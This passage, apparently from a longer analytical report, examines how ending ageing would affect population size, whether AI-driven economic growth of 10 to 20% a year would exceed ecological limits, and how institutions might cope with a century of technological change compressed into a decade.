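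Despite the epidemic, the death rate in 1971 was still well below its 1953 level. Most cases were a milder type of malaria, and patients could get better treatment than in the 1930s. This is another sign that Ceylon's gains depended on more than DDT, and that a country relying on spraying alone could have lost much more.

Keeping malaria away required continued spending on a disease that people had almost stopped seeing. A treatment for ageing that patients had to take for life would need similar upkeep, and an interruption in supply could endanger the people who depended on it. Resistance is a less general worry, because an ageing body doesn't evolve resistance to a drug as mosquitoes do to insecticides, although cancers can.

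### Saving children and saving the old

The main difference between the post-war gains and life extension is the age of the people saved. Many of the people saved after 1945 were children, who later had children of their own. A newborn girl saved in Ceylon in 1953 was 28 in 1981, when women there had 3.3 children on average, according to Country Studies. Saving 1,000 children, half of them girls, would therefore have added about 1,650 people in the next generation. Saving 1,000 people aged 80 adds 1,000 people and, unless the treatment also restores fertility, no children. The population could still become very large if hardly anyone died, but it would grow steadily instead of compounding.

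The costs would also differ. Ceylon had to build schools and then wait years for the children to start work. Old people restored to health could work immediately, but any extra pension payments would begin immediately too. A government would not get the 15 or 20 years of warning that Ceylon had before the extra children needed jobs.

Ringel, Ringel and Caplan (2025), in *Why We Can Thrive past Seventy‐Five*, use malaria to argue that longer lives won't overcrowd the planet. They say that as fewer children died of it, birth rates fell by even more, so population growth slowed. That may be true in the long run, but Acemoglu and Johnson found that even after 40 to 60 years, the fall in fertility had not made up for the extra survival. Parents may have fewer children when more of them survive, but they have no similar reason to do so when grandparents live longer. Ringel and colleagues have stronger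 evidence in Italy, Japan and Korea, where people live long lives and birth rates are already so low that the population is shrinking. Such a country could keep many more old people alive before its population grew.

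## Population if people stopped ageing

One of the main objections to ending ageing is that the planet would fill up. Two-thirds of the people in a Pew survey on life extension shared this worry, according to ORBITER's *The Ethical Conundrum of Life Extension*, and the philosopher Peter Singer thinks there would "soon be more people than the world can support". Nobody knows how many children people would have if they lived for centuries, so we can't calculate whether Singer is right, but we can calculate how strongly population size would depend on that number.

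### Births per year times years of life

If annual births and death rates stay the same for long enough, a population settles at births per year multiplied by life expectancy. Similarly, a club that admits ten members a year, each of whom stays for five years, ends up with fifty members. The world has about 132 million births a year. The last column of the table shows how many births a year would hold the population at today's level of roughly 8.3 billion.

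| Life expectancy | Eventual population at 132 million births a year | Births a year that would keep 8.3 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 73 years | 9.6 billion | 114 million |
| 150 years | 19.8 billion | 55 million |
| 1,000 years | 132 billion | 8.3 million |

A world of 132 billion people sounds like a catastrophe, but it would take a very long time to arrive. Suppose ageing stopped tomorrow for everyone, leaving a constant 0.1% chance of dying each year. If $B$ is the number of births a year and $\lambda$ the chance of dying, the population after $t$ years is

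$$P(t)=\frac{B}{\lambda}-\left(\frac{B}{\lambda}-P(0)\right)e^{-\lambda t}.$$

If births stayed at 132 million a year, the population would reach 20 billion after a century, 57 billion after five centuries and 87 billion after a thousand years.

The population would grow by about 1.5% a year at first, which is slower than the 2% of the 1960s. In 2002 S. Jay Olshansky, the sceptic about radical life extension, said that even "literal immortality" would make the United States population grow more slowly than it did in the baby boom after the Second World War, as quoted in More's *Overcoming Population Arguments to Living Longer*. These comparisons are less reassuring than they sound, because falling birth rates slowed the growth of the 1960s, and birth rates now have much less room to fall.

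### When each generation is smaller than the last

Births probably would fall, though, and then the answer changes completely. Suppose nobody ever died, and each generation were $R$ times the size of the one before. A generation of size $G$ would have $GR$ children, $GR^2$ grandchildren and so on, and if $R$ is less than 1, the total approaches a limit:

$$G+GR+GR^2+\dots=\frac{G}{1-R}.$$

$R$ is roughly half the number of children per woman. At 1.5 children, $R$ is 0.75, so a thousand people would have 750 children, about 560 grandchildren and about 420 great-grandchildren. The total, including the original thousand, would approach 4,000 but never exceed it. At $R=1$, every generation adds as many people as the last, so the population grows without limit. Above 1, each generation adds more people than the last.

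Gavrilov and Gavrilova (2010) used this series in *Demographic Consequences of Defeating Aging* to argue that immortality, parenthood and a sustainable population are compatible. In their example, a population of immortals with one child per couple would only double. The same two demographers wrote the 2025 paper on how death rates converge in very old age.

That is correct for a generation that has not had children yet. Real populations also include people who have already had theirs, so they would grow by less. About 4 billion people alive today are under 30. If we treat them as the generation $G$ and assume that everyone older has finished having children, we get a rough figure for a world in which nobody dies.

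| Children per woman | $R$ | Total descended from $G$, including $G$ | Eventual world population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.33 × $G$ | about 10 billion |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 2 × $G$ | about 12 billion |
| 1.5 | 0.75 | 4 × $G$ | about 20 billion |
| 1.8 | 0.9 | 10 × $G$ | about 44 billion |
| 2.0 | 1 | no limit | no limit |

The difference between 1.5 and 1.8 children per woman hardly matters today, since a population eventually shrinks at either rate. Without deaths, the higher rate would lead to 24 billion more people. The world average is now a little over two.

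### The age at which people have children

If nobody dies, having the same number of children later in life postpones the final population total but doesn't change it. At $R=0.75$, a population takes seven further generations to get 90% of the way to its limit. That is about 210 years if parents are 30 on average when their children are born, and 420 years if they are 60.

If people do eventually die, having children later also makes the population smaller. In a society with replacement fertility where people live 75 years and have children at 30, two and a half generations are alive at once. If people lived 150 years and still had children at 30, five generations would be alive at once, and the population would double. If they also waited until 60 to have children, only two and a half generations would be alive at once, and the population would be no larger than it was with 75-year lives.

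Most women can't have children at 60, so this would require a treatment that also prolonged fertility. Fight Aging!'s *A Demographic Model of a World with Negligible Senescence* describes a global model in which technology ends infertility and nearly all deaths from disease. Prolonging fertility could just as easily raise the population. The figure of 1.5 children is a lifetime total for women with about 30 fertile years. A woman who had one child every 60 years would have a very low yearly birth rate, but she would have five children after three centuries. Low birth rates in Italy or Korea are therefore very weak evidence of how many children women would have if they stayed fertile for centuries.

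### Davis's formula

The philosopher John K. Davis and the demographer Shahin Davoudpour built a formula that combines these factors with deaths from causes other than ageing. Davis (2023) reports in *Life Extension and Overpopulation* that a life expectancy of 120 would not add significantly to the population at the fertility rates of rich countries. A life expectancy of about 1,000, his figure for a complete halt to ageing, could cause severe overpopulation even at very low fertility.

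His result for 120 years has independent support. *Long-term population projections* (Spears, Vyas and colleagues, 2024) projects the world's population if fertility stayed below replacement for centuries. If fertility settled at 1.2 children per woman, the present level in East Asia, the population would fall below a billion soon after 2340. This assumes that life expectancy reaches 100, but the decline is very similar if it reaches 120. Forty extra years of life would delay the decline but not prevent it.

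An earlier projection by Davis and Davoudpour considers an intermediate case. In ORBITER, Davis describes a billion people who live 150 years on average and have 1.5 children per woman, and whose number triples in 125 years. The series above gives almost the same answer, since at 30 years per generation the original billion and their next four generations add up to 3.05 billion. Davis adds that the population would then stay at 3 billion indefinitely, which can't be right. Each new generation is three-quarters the size of the one before, so once the first generation starts to die at 150, the total falls by about a quarter every 30 years.

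A population of people who lived for 1,000 years would eventually decline in the same way, but perhaps only after many centuries of crowding. Whether the crowding was severe would depend on how many people the Earth can support, which cannot be calculated from a demographic formula.

### Sweden without ageing

Gavrilov and Gavrilova also made the projections that advocates of life extension cite most often. They chose Sweden because it has very good records. Sweden had 9 million people in 2005, and they expected its population to fall by a third by 2105 with ordinary ageing. The other scenarios are set out by More.

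| Assumption | Change in Sweden's population, 2005 to 2105 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary ageing | about −33% |
| 10% of people stop ageing at 60 | −28% |
| 10% at first, then another 1% each year, with 5% always refusing | −13.5% |
| Everyone stops ageing at 60 | +22% |
| Rejuvenation from 40, down to the death rates of a ten-year-old | +47% |

A rise of 22% in a century is small, so a cure for ageing would not swamp a rich country within a few decades. But the 22% is measured from the starting population, which would otherwise shrink. With no ageing after 60, Sweden would have about 11 million people at the end of the century instead of 6 million, or roughly 80% more.

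The treatment was also fairly weak by the standards of this debate. People who stop ageing at 60 keep the death rate of a 60-year-old, so half the men would still die by age 134 and half the women by 180, far short of Davis's 1,000 years.

The projection also shows less population growth because it stops after 100 years, in 2105. A Swedish girl born in 2005 would then be 100 and could expect to live for decades more. Had she aged normally, she would probably have died only in the last 10 or 15 years of the projection, so the treatment would have had little time to affect the count. Most of the people born after her would have been alive in 2105 anyway. In the series with $R=0.75$ and 30 years between generations, the population after 90 years has reached about two-thirds of its final size. At $R=1$ or above, the population never stops growing, so a 100-year projection covers only the beginning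 of the growth.

In *An Interview With Leonid Gavrilov And Natalia Gavrilova*, the two demographers say that population growth levels off because Swedish women have fewer than two children on average, which makes a "chain reaction" impossible. Asked how much the world's population would grow, they say this would need a special study and the result would depend on assumptions about future fertility. Advocates should be equally careful about applying the Swedish figures to countries where women have four or five children.

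Sweden has since grown instead of shrinking, mostly because of immigration. Statistics Sweden's *The future population of Sweden 2024-2070* counts 10.5 million people in 2023 and projects 11.8 million in 2070. So the agency expects Sweden, with ordinary ageing, to pass the total that Gavrilov and Gavrilova forecast for a Sweden without ageing, and to do so decades earlier. This doesn't undermine their argument about fertility, because immigration doesn't add to the world's population, but it does show how quickly a hundred-year forecast for one country can go wrong.

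### Does fertility settle the matter?

*Is Concern With Overpopulation a Good Argument Against Radical Life Extension?* (2022) argues that fertility affects population size more than longevity does, and that industrialisation will probably keep fertility low. More, who hopes to live long enough to see ageing defeated, says that the length of life has no effect on the exponential growth rate and changes only "the constant of the equation".

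This is true as long as people eventually die and have their children at the same ages as before. But the constant can be large. At replacement fertility, raising life expectancy from 75 to 1,000 multiplies the population by 13, even though the long-run growth rate stays at zero. More's argument works well for an extra 20 or 30 years of life, and Davis's formula also gives a reassuring answer in that range.

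More also argues that letting old people die to make room is as wrong as a doctor refusing to treat a child with pneumonia because the child might go on to inconvenience other people. If there are too many people, he would reduce births by paying for contraception and family planning in poor countries. Russell gave much the same answer in 1951 to people who wanted to hold back malaria control.

For many countries the immediate problem is too few people, and longer lives could help. Gietel-Basten, Pothisiri and Scherbov (2025), in *Investments in health and mortality reduction to address population decline*, compared what would happen if a country's death rates immediately dropped to Japan's with what would happen if its fertility immediately rose to replacement level, leaving out migration in both cases. The results for 13 European countries with shrinking populations were as follows.

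| Scenario | Combined population in 2050 |
|---|---|
| No change in policy (267.3 million in 2022) | 233.5 million |
| Replacement fertility at once | 253.2 million |
| Japanese death rates at once | 265.6 million |

In 28 of the countries and territories studied, preventing deaths did more than raising births to limit population decline. Much of the effect comes from places such as Bulgaria and Latvia, where many men die in middle age. In Italy, where people already live almost as long as the Japanese, matching Japan's death rates would add only about 600,000 people to a projected 2050 population of 50.4 million. A country like Italy would need treatments for ageing itself to get a similar benefit.

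Even those would only delay the decline if fertility stayed low, but the delay could be valuable. Spears and colleagues found that the eventual size of the world's population depends heavily on when fertility recovers. If fertility began to return to replacement level in 2125, the population would settle at about 8 billion, but if the recovery began in 2175, it could settle at between 2 and 4 billion. A few extra decades of life could keep the population from falling as far before birth rates recovered.

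### Whether eight billion is already too many

All this assumes that a stable or slowly growing population would be acceptable. Cafaro (2026), in *A new definition of global overpopulation, explained and applied*, thinks there are already too many people. For the world to count as overpopulated on his definition, people must be either degrading essential ecosystems in ways that could seriously harm present and future generations, or displacing wild species so thoroughly as to threaten a mass extinction. An unprecedentedly large population must also be part of the cause, and a smaller one must make it significantly more likely that we avoid the damage.

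Cafaro finds that the world meets the definition in several ways. He cites the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which named population growth and rising income per person as the strongest drivers of carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels in the 2010s. He also points out that vertebrate populations fell by 69% over 50 years in which the number of people doubled. (That figure is the average decline across monitored populations, not the share of all wild vertebrates lost.) He cites an assessment that humanity has crossed six of nine planetary boundaries, and says that a population that levels off at 10 billion would still be unsustainable.

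The last condition is easy to meet. Fewer people would make almost any environmental problem easier to solve, but so would cleaner power stations or eating less beef. Meeting the definition therefore shows that population is one of the causes, but not that it is the best one to work on. Cafaro favours working on population because he expects people to resist cuts in consumption and doubts that better technology will be enough, whereas most people already choose small families once they have contraception and education. That is a reasonable judgement about politics, but it depends on one's expectations about technology and resource use per person.

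Cafaro's case isn't directed at life extension, but it makes the objection to life extension much stronger. In his humane route to a smaller population, people have fewer than two children each, and deaths outnumber births after a generation or two. This would stop working if hardly anyone died. Even at Hong Kong's fertility of 0.75 children per woman, the lowest that Gietel-Basten and colleagues list, a world without deaths would end up with nearly 11 billion people. Anyone who agrees with Cafaro that 8 billion is too many therefore has reason to fear a cure for ageing, even one that led to no growth. If births fall far enough, people who think the Earth could feed 12 billion without lasting damage have much less to fear.

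### Choosing between more life and more children

To limit population growth, Davis proposes a policy he calls Forced Choice, under which anyone could take the treatment, but those who did would have to accept a limit on children. He calculated that with a life expectancy of 150 and a limit averaging half a child per woman, the population would grow by about a third and then fall. That limit amounts to one child for every two women, which is lower than the fertility rate of any country today.

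Davis defends the policy on two grounds. The first is John Stuart Mill's harm principle, which allows the state to restrict people's liberty in order to prevent harm to others. Overcrowding would harm those who couldn't afford the treatment or didn't want it. The second is consent, since people who take the treatment know the terms. They might object that being forced to choose is itself a harm. Davis answers that if failing to get what you want counted as a harm, the state couldn't even ban drunk driving.

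He also suggests that a right to medical care may cover only a normal lifespan. This argument seems weaker, because medicine keeps changing what is normal. A doctor in 1900 could have used the same reasoning to deny treatment to anyone over 70.

Enforcing such a rule would be hard. A government would have to know who had taken the treatment, even if they took it in another country, and people could get around the rule by having three children first and starting treatment at 50. The penalties are troubling too. Fines would let the rich pay to break the rule, and withdrawing the treatment from a parent would make that person age and die. China's one-child policy is the obvious precedent, but More points out that Chinese fertility had already fallen from six children per woman to fewer than three before the policy began.

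Davis considers the objection that developing radical life extension is probably wrong, because society probably won't manage to limit births and severe overpopulation will probably follow. He rejects this conclusion. The objection does look too strong for modest gains in lifespan, which need no limit on births in countries with low fertility, but it is serious for lives of 1,000 years. A government might do better with a rule about timing, such as a wait of several decades before a second child, because later births reduce the population without requiring anyone to remain childless, though it would still need to know who had taken the treatment.

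The public may be more willing to accept a smaller population than these difficulties suggest. The philosopher John Harris, who believes we have a duty to extend life as far as we can, has suggested that it might be better to limit reproduction than lifespans. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics* (Savulescu, 2025) describes an unpublished survey that asked 198 British people to choose between imaginary future worlds.

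| Fewer, longer lives | More, shorter lives | Preferred fewer | Preferred more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million people living 100 years | 64 million living 75 years | 69% | 31% |
| 2 million living 200 years | 64 million living 100 years | 52% | 48% |
| 2 million living 200 years | 8 million living 150 years | 36% | 64% |

In the first comparison, most respondents preferred the world with one twenty-fourth as many total years of life. They seem to have cared much more about how long each person lived than about how many people there were. This preference faded once lives were long enough, and beyond about 150 years most respondents preferred more people to longer lives. With only 198 respondents, the 52% to 48% result is effectively a tie.

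This gives some support to Harris, and to policies that trade births for lifespans of up to about 150 years, but none to a world of a few people living for 1,000 years. The questions were also about strangers in the future. Preferring a world with fewer people is much easier than giving up a second child of one's own, which is the choice people would face under Davis's policy.

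## The argument that AI-driven growth would exceed ecological limits

The strain people put on the planet depends on both population and what each person consumes. If AI made the economy grow much faster, consumption could rise sharply even with a stable population. Nate Hagens, who hosts a podcast on energy and ecology, made this argument in February 2026 in reply to Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology*.

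Hagens finds the phrase "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" useful, but he points out that a country has a metabolism, and this one needs electricity, cooling water, concrete, copper and chips. He thinks AI companies are already outbidding other people for these resources. He complains that Amodei's essay has almost nothing about energy, water, materials or ecological limits.

He also asks what goals the geniuses would serve. He credits Dennis Meadows, a co-author of the 1972 book *The Limits to Growth*, with the idea that new tools only amplify the priorities of whoever holds them. If companies and governments want more production and consumption, AI will help them get it. Hagens doubts that the 10 to 20% annual economic growth Amodei hopes for is physically possible.

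Hagens doesn't discuss medicine, but his argument bears on it because Amodei predicts the cures and the growth together. Amodei's January essay lists biomedical innovation among the advances that are "almost guaranteed" to speed up growth. In September he predicted, in a single sentence, cures for most major diseases and much faster growth. If that growth would badly damage the living world, it matters a great deal whether people could have the cures without the growth.

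### What 10 or 20% a year would require

An economy that grows by 10% a year is 2.6 times larger after ten years, and one that grows by 20% is 6.2 times larger. If $g$ is the growth rate, resource use stays flat only if the amount used per unit of output falls each year by

$$1-\frac{1}{1+g},$$

which is about 9% a year for the slower rate and 17% for the faster one.

The best long record of this kind is for energy intensity, the energy used per unit of output. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, expected it to fall by 1.8% in 2025, after a 1% fall in 2024 (*Global progress on energy efficiency picks up in 2025*, 2025). It fell by an average of about 2% a year from 2010 to 2019 and 1.3% a year after that. In 2023 nearly 200 governments agreed to aim for a rate of 4% a year by 2030, but the IEA expected the United States and the European Union to achieve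 less than 1% in 2025.

The table shows how energy use would change over ten years at the recent rate of improvement and at the governments' target. The growth rate in the first row is close to the world's present rate.

| Annual growth | Economy after ten years | Energy use if intensity falls 1.3% a year | Energy use if intensity falls 4% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1.3 times | 1.2 times | 0.9 times |
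| 10% | 2.6 times | 2.3 times | 1.7 times |
| 20% | 6.2 times | 5.4 times | 4.1 times |

If governments met a target they are missing by a wide margin, energy use would fall slightly at today's economic growth rate but rise by about 70% at the lower of Amodei's two rates.

China's economy grew by about 10% a year between 2000 and 2010, and its energy use more than doubled, much as in the table's second row. That growth came largely from steel, cement and construction, and growth from AI might need less of them. But Amodei's 2024 essay presented 20% growth as a dream scenario for developing countries in particular. These countries still lack a lot of housing, roads and power lines, so growth there would be harder to achieve without steel and cement. Because they would start from a small base, though, their growth would add less to the world total than the table suggests.

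AI that could make the world economy grow by an unprecedented 10 to 20% a year, as forecast, might also improve efficiency faster than ever before. But designs can improve much faster than equipment can be replaced. Steelworks and power stations last for decades, and cars for about 15 years. Even if perfect designs were available tomorrow, cutting energy per unit of output by 17% a year would mean scrapping a lot of working equipment early.

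Hagens's doubt that such growth is physically possible is justified over a longer period if energy use grows as fast as the economy. Almost all the energy people use ends up as heat. They now use about 20 trillion watts, which is too little to warm the planet much. If that rate grew by 10% a year, then after about 48 years the heat alone would warm the planet as strongly as a doubling of carbon dioxide does, even if power stations emitted no carbon. A decade of such growth wouldn't bring energy use near that level. Solar panels and wind turbines would largely avoid this warming, because they capture energy that would mostly have become heat anyway.

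### Shortages slow growth, but pollution often doesn't

Hagens worries both that materials will run short and that growth will damage nature. He notes that silver had passed $115 an ounce and that the world's expected need for copper far exceeds projected supply. But if copper is too scarce for the economy to grow by 20% a year, the economy will grow more slowly and do less damage, so the two worries partly conflict.

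The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports that shortages of gas turbines, transformers and memory chips make the most aggressive forecasts for data centres less likely in the near term. High prices also encourage miners to dig more and manufacturers to find substitutes. In the meantime, a hospital or a solar company may not be able to outbid a technology company for a transformer.

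Prices often don't limit ecological damage in this way. A farmer pays for fertiliser but usually not for the fish that die when it washes into the sea, so fertiliser use can keep rising long after the harm outweighs the benefit. Such unpriced damage is a stronger reason to worry about fast growth than the price of silver.

### What it means to cross a planetary boundary

Scientists at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK) in Germany publish a yearly assessment of nine planetary boundaries. According to PIK's *Planetary Health Check* (2026), people have now crossed seven of them, one more than in the assessment Cafaro cites. All seven are at their worst recorded values, as Thompson (2026), in *9 ‘boundaries’ keep Earth livable. We’ve breached 7 of them*, reports. Sangomla (2026), in *Seven of nine planetary boundaries transgressed with worsening trends*, separates them by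 severity:

- **High risk:** climate change, damage to the web of living species, the flow of nitrogen and phosphorus (mainly from fertiliser), and synthetic substances such as plastics.
- **Increasing risk:** changes in land use, changes in fresh water, and the growing acidity of the oceans.

Crossing a boundary raises the risk of harm but doesn't trigger a sudden collapse. Katherine Richardson, who led the 2023 assessment, told Scientific American that it is like high blood pressure, which raises the risk of a heart attack but doesn't guarantee one. Many scientists put the safe limit for carbon dioxide in the air at 350 parts per million, which the world passed in 1987. The level is now 426, up from 280 before the industrial revolution.

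The boundaries apply to physical things such as gases, nutrients and forest cover, not to the size of the economy. Economies of the same size can affect these things very differently. Since countries agreed in 1987 to phase out the chemicals destroying the ozone layer, the world economy has more than doubled and the layer has begun to heal. Globaïa's *Planetary Health Check 2026* (2026), an interactive companion to the assessment, presents this as proof that countries can defend a limit by acting together. This case was easier than most because only a few companies made the chemicals and substitutes soon became available.

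But keeping resource use flat may not be enough to stay within the boundaries. If emissions stayed at their current level, carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would keep rising by two or three parts per million a year. To halve emissions over ten years, an economy growing by 10% a year would have to cut emissions per unit of output by about 15% a year, and one growing by 20% would have to cut them by about 22%. Some of that cut can come from cleaner energy rather than energy efficiency.

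Nature's capacity to absorb carbon dioxide may be shrinking too. Forests and soils take up part of what people emit, but heat, drought and fire weaken them. We Don't Have Time's *Seven of the nine planetary boundaries are broken* (2026) reports that scientists ask whether current models overestimate how much carbon these sinks will keep absorbing. If the models do, the same growth would cause more warming than governments now expect.

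### Electricity and water for data centres

Data centres of all kinds used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, and the IEA expects them to use about 950 in 2030. That would be slightly more than the IEA says Japan uses today, but only about 3% of the world's electricity. The IEA expects their emissions to double to around 350 million tonnes by 2035, about 2% of the electricity sector's total.

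Those shares are small, but demand is growing fast and is geographically concentrated. Electricity use by data centres built mainly for AI rose by 50% in 2025. In the United States, data centres of all kinds accounted for around half of that year's growth in electricity use, according to the IEA's *Electricity demand grew more than twice as fast as overall energy demand*. A town beside a cluster of new data centres could face higher bills or a new gas plant even if the global figures barely change.

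The same is true of water. US data centres directly consumed 66 billion litres in 2023, three times as much as in 2014, according to the Environmental Law Institute's *AI's Cooling Problem*. That is about 200 litres per American for the whole year, less than the average American uses at home in a day. The power stations that supply the data centres also consume water, probably more than the data centres do. The Information cites a Bloomberg finding that almost two-thirds of the new US data centres built or in development since 2022 are in places where water supplies are already under heavy strain.

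Amodei lists data-centre water use among "issues that aren't actually problems". That is reasonable for the country as a whole, but less convincing for a dry county that has just acquired several data centres. *Five Concerns About AI Data Centers, and What to Do About Them* (2026), from the Washington technology policy think tank ITIF, more usefully focuses on where a data centre gets its water, how it uses that water, and whether it returns it in a way that sustains local ecosystems. Companies currently measure this too differently to be compared properly.

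In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei says AI companies should pay for any rise in electricity prices they cause, and that Anthropic has promised to do so. He sees hostility to data centres as largely an outlet for wider anxiety about AI and the economy. Compensation would protect people from higher bills, but it wouldn't reduce air pollution near gas plants. It also doesn't address Hagens's larger point, because the growth that data centres make possible could be harmful even if the data centres themselves were fairly harmless.

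### Why efficiency can raise total use

The chips and software that run AI are becoming more efficient, and the IEA estimates that the energy needed for a given AI task has been falling at least tenfold each year. Yet AI's total energy use keeps rising, partly because of a rebound effect. When something takes less energy it usually gets cheaper, so people use more of it. In the 1860s the economist William Stanley Jevons noticed that better steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal, because engines had become worth using in many more places.

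Whether greater efficiency reduces total energy use depends on how much demand grows in response. If each task takes half the energy, total use falls by a quarter when people run 50% more tasks, but rises by half when they run three times as many. If AI's energy use per task fell tenfold while its total electricity use rose 50%, it would be doing about 15 times as many tasks.

People also use AI more because it can do more, so efficiency doesn't explain all of that extra work. AI agents, for example, can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy per request as a simple text answer, and many people would want them even if energy per task had stayed the same. The figures show that efficiency hasn't kept AI's total energy use down, but they don't show how much of the increase efficiency caused.

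Rebounds are usually smaller where people can have enough of something. A family with a well-insulated house may keep it a little warmer, but won't heat it to 40 degrees. The family may spend the savings on a flight, though, which is a rebound elsewhere in the economy. There is no obvious point at which companies would have enough useful work from AI.

### Could the economy grow without using more?

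The usual reply to Hagens is that economic growth is an increase in the value of what people buy, not its weight. Better software can add as much to the economy as a new car and need far less metal. Economists call the separation of growth from resource use decoupling. It is relative if resource use grows more slowly than the economy, and absolute if resource use falls while the economy grows.

Relative decoupling is common. According to the IEA's *State of Energy Policy 2026* (2026), the world uses about 30% less energy per unit of output than in 2000. But the economy has more than doubled since then, so total energy use has still risen by around half. Absolute decoupling also happens. Britain has roughly halved its greenhouse gas emissions since 1990 while its economy has grown by about three-quarters. Its emissions per unit of output fell by a little under 4% a year, partly because it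 closed coal plants and imported more manufactured goods. That is less than half the rate needed to keep emissions flat with 10% annual growth.

The IEA looked at how AI could raise productivity task by task and concluded that the extra growth would increase world energy demand in 2035 by only 1 to 4%. Most of the gains would come in rich countries and in office-based services, which need relatively little energy for each extra dollar of output. This supports the decoupling reply for modest growth, but the model wasn't designed for an economy that grows by 10 to 20% a year.

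AI could also speed up the move to clean energy. Technology companies signed around 40% of all corporate deals to buy renewable power in 2025, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. Data-centre operators have also made conditional agreements to buy power from 45 gigawatts of small nuclear reactors, up from 25 at the end of 2024. But they are also planning gas plants on their own sites, whose capacity could reach 15 to 27 gigawatts by 2030.

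The IEA also thinks that well-documented uses of AI, such as running factories more efficiently, could save 13 exajoules by 2035 if companies adopted them widely. That is nearly four times the electricity it expects data centres to use in 2030. AI could therefore save more energy than it consumes, though rebounds would probably reduce the saving. But 13 exajoules is only 3% of the energy otherwise used. If the economy grew by 10% a year and energy intensity improved at the recent rate, growth would cancel the saving in about four months. More powerful AI might do much better by making solar power or batteries far cheaper, and this is the best reason to doubt Hagens's pessimism. Such advances would help much less with fertiliser, plastics or the clearing of forests.

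### Could people have the cures without the growth?

Health care accounts for about 10% of the world's spending and, by common estimates, about 5% of its greenhouse gas emissions. Doubling health care as it is now provided would therefore raise emissions by about 5%. By comparison, one year of 10% economic growth would raise total energy use by more than 8%, if energy use per unit of output kept falling at the recent rate.

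Cures might reduce medicine's use of resources. A patient with failed kidneys typically needs dialysis three times a week, which takes hundreds of litres of purified water, electricity and a lot of disposable plastic. A treatment that restored the kidneys would end the need for dialysis. People who live longer would consume more over their lifetimes, but the resulting population growth would be slow compared with economic growth of 10 or 20% a year.

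It may be hard to get cures from AI without also getting faster economic growth, because of who pays for AI. Five technology companies invested more than $400 billion in 2025, and the IEA expected them to invest 75% more in 2026. That would be around $700 billion, more than twice what the world's drug companies spend on research. Revenue from medicine alone could hardly pay for data centres on this scale. Their owners also need to sell AI to advertisers, banks, oil companies and other customers, so AI that finds cures will probably arrive along with AI that speeds up the rest of the economy. Hagens speculates that governments are counting on AI-driven growth to keep their debts manageable. If so, they would be reluctant to restrain that growth.

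But governments can restrain the damage without giving up the technology. Suppose AI helps a fishing fleet find fish twice as fast. The stock will collapse sooner if the crews can keep whatever they catch, but under a fixed, enforced quota they will land the same number of fish with less fuel. In both cases the tool amplifies what its owners want, as Meadows said, but the quota limits the harm. Whether governments could write and enforce enough such rules in time depends on how fast institutions can change.

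Hagens's argument is therefore strongest against very fast growth under present incentives, which let companies profit from using up resources they don't pay for. Better incentives might make growth of 10% a year tolerable if most of it came from services and clean energy. Growth of 20% would probably do serious damage even then, unless very little of it involved mining, farming or building.

The argument gives little reason to hold back medical research. If fertiliser is killing fish, a government can limit fertiliser without delaying a cancer drug.

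## A century of change in a decade and the limits of institutions

A fishing quota protects the stock only if a government passes and enforces it in time. In Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and his co-author Fin Moorhouse argue that AI will probably bring a century of technological progress in less than ten years, and that human decision-making will struggle to keep up. (Forethought is a research group that studies how the world might handle advanced AI.)

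The worry is older than AI. *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen, 2024) quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who wrote in a 1955 essay that further acceleration could "no longer be absorbed as in the past". Earlier generations had coped partly by spreading new technology over more territory, but by the 1950s its effects reached the whole Earth.

### How a century could fit into a decade

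The forecast depends on how quickly research effort could grow. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. In early 2025, the computing power available for running AI models was growing about 2.5-fold a year, and the cost of running a model of a given ability was falling about tenfold a year. At those rates, companies could run about 25 times as many AI researchers each year as the year before. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI will probably match the combined research effort of all human scientists within two decades. After that, total research effort would grow far faster than it ever has.

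Doubling research effort less than doubles progress, because researchers make the easy discoveries first and often duplicate one another's work. One estimate that allows for this is that a century of progress in ten years would require research effort to grow about 600-fold by the end of the decade. In the same source's cautious scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold in a decade. Even if slow experiments and scarce equipment raised the requirement to 10,000-fold, that growth would provide about a thousand times the effort needed.

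That margin matters less in medicine, because researchers still have to wait for patients' bodies to respond. MacAskill and Moorhouse list drug development among the slower fields, and say there could be a century of progress overall even if medicine made none. So governments might have to deal with new weapons, mass automation and many other changes before most cures arrive.

### The last century in ten years

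One thought experiment squeezes everything that happened from 1925 to 2025 into the ten years after 1925. Astronauts land on the Moon in mid-1929. Scientists discover nuclear fission in 1926 and test an atomic bomb about 200 days later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, thought that with only 24 hours to decide, the president and his advisers would have chosen a course "filled with far more risks".

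In vitro fertilisation is a less dramatic example. The first baby conceived this way was born in Britain in 1978. The government set up a committee of inquiry, which took two years to report, and Parliament passed a law on embryo research and fertility treatment in 1990. At ten times the speed, the committee would have had about ten weeks and the whole process would have taken 15 months. Other committees would have been rushing to deal with organ transplants, genetic engineering and the internet at about the same time.

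Faster change is a problem because people don't speed up with it. If everything sped up equally, they would have as much time relative to events as before. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the mismatch to living through the real century while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

### Why some decisions take so long

Some delays come from fixed schedules. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the example of the first COVID vaccine in the United States. The Food and Drug Administration held the key meeting on it almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly because the agency must announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead. Congress could shorten the notice period, though outsiders would then have less time to prepare objections.

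Other delays exist because people need time to rearrange their lives. In 1983, Congress decided to raise the age for a full state pension from 65 to 67. The change will be complete in 2027, 44 years later. Faster calculation wouldn't have shortened the delay much, since it was meant to avoid surprising people about to retire.

One institution's slowness can also give another time to prepare. A proper trial of a drug against ageing would take about a decade, so pension ministries would have years of warning if people waited for the result. But clinics could sell the drug abroad before then, and savers and insurers could react to early news, as de Grey feared.

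### Which dangers come from faster biology

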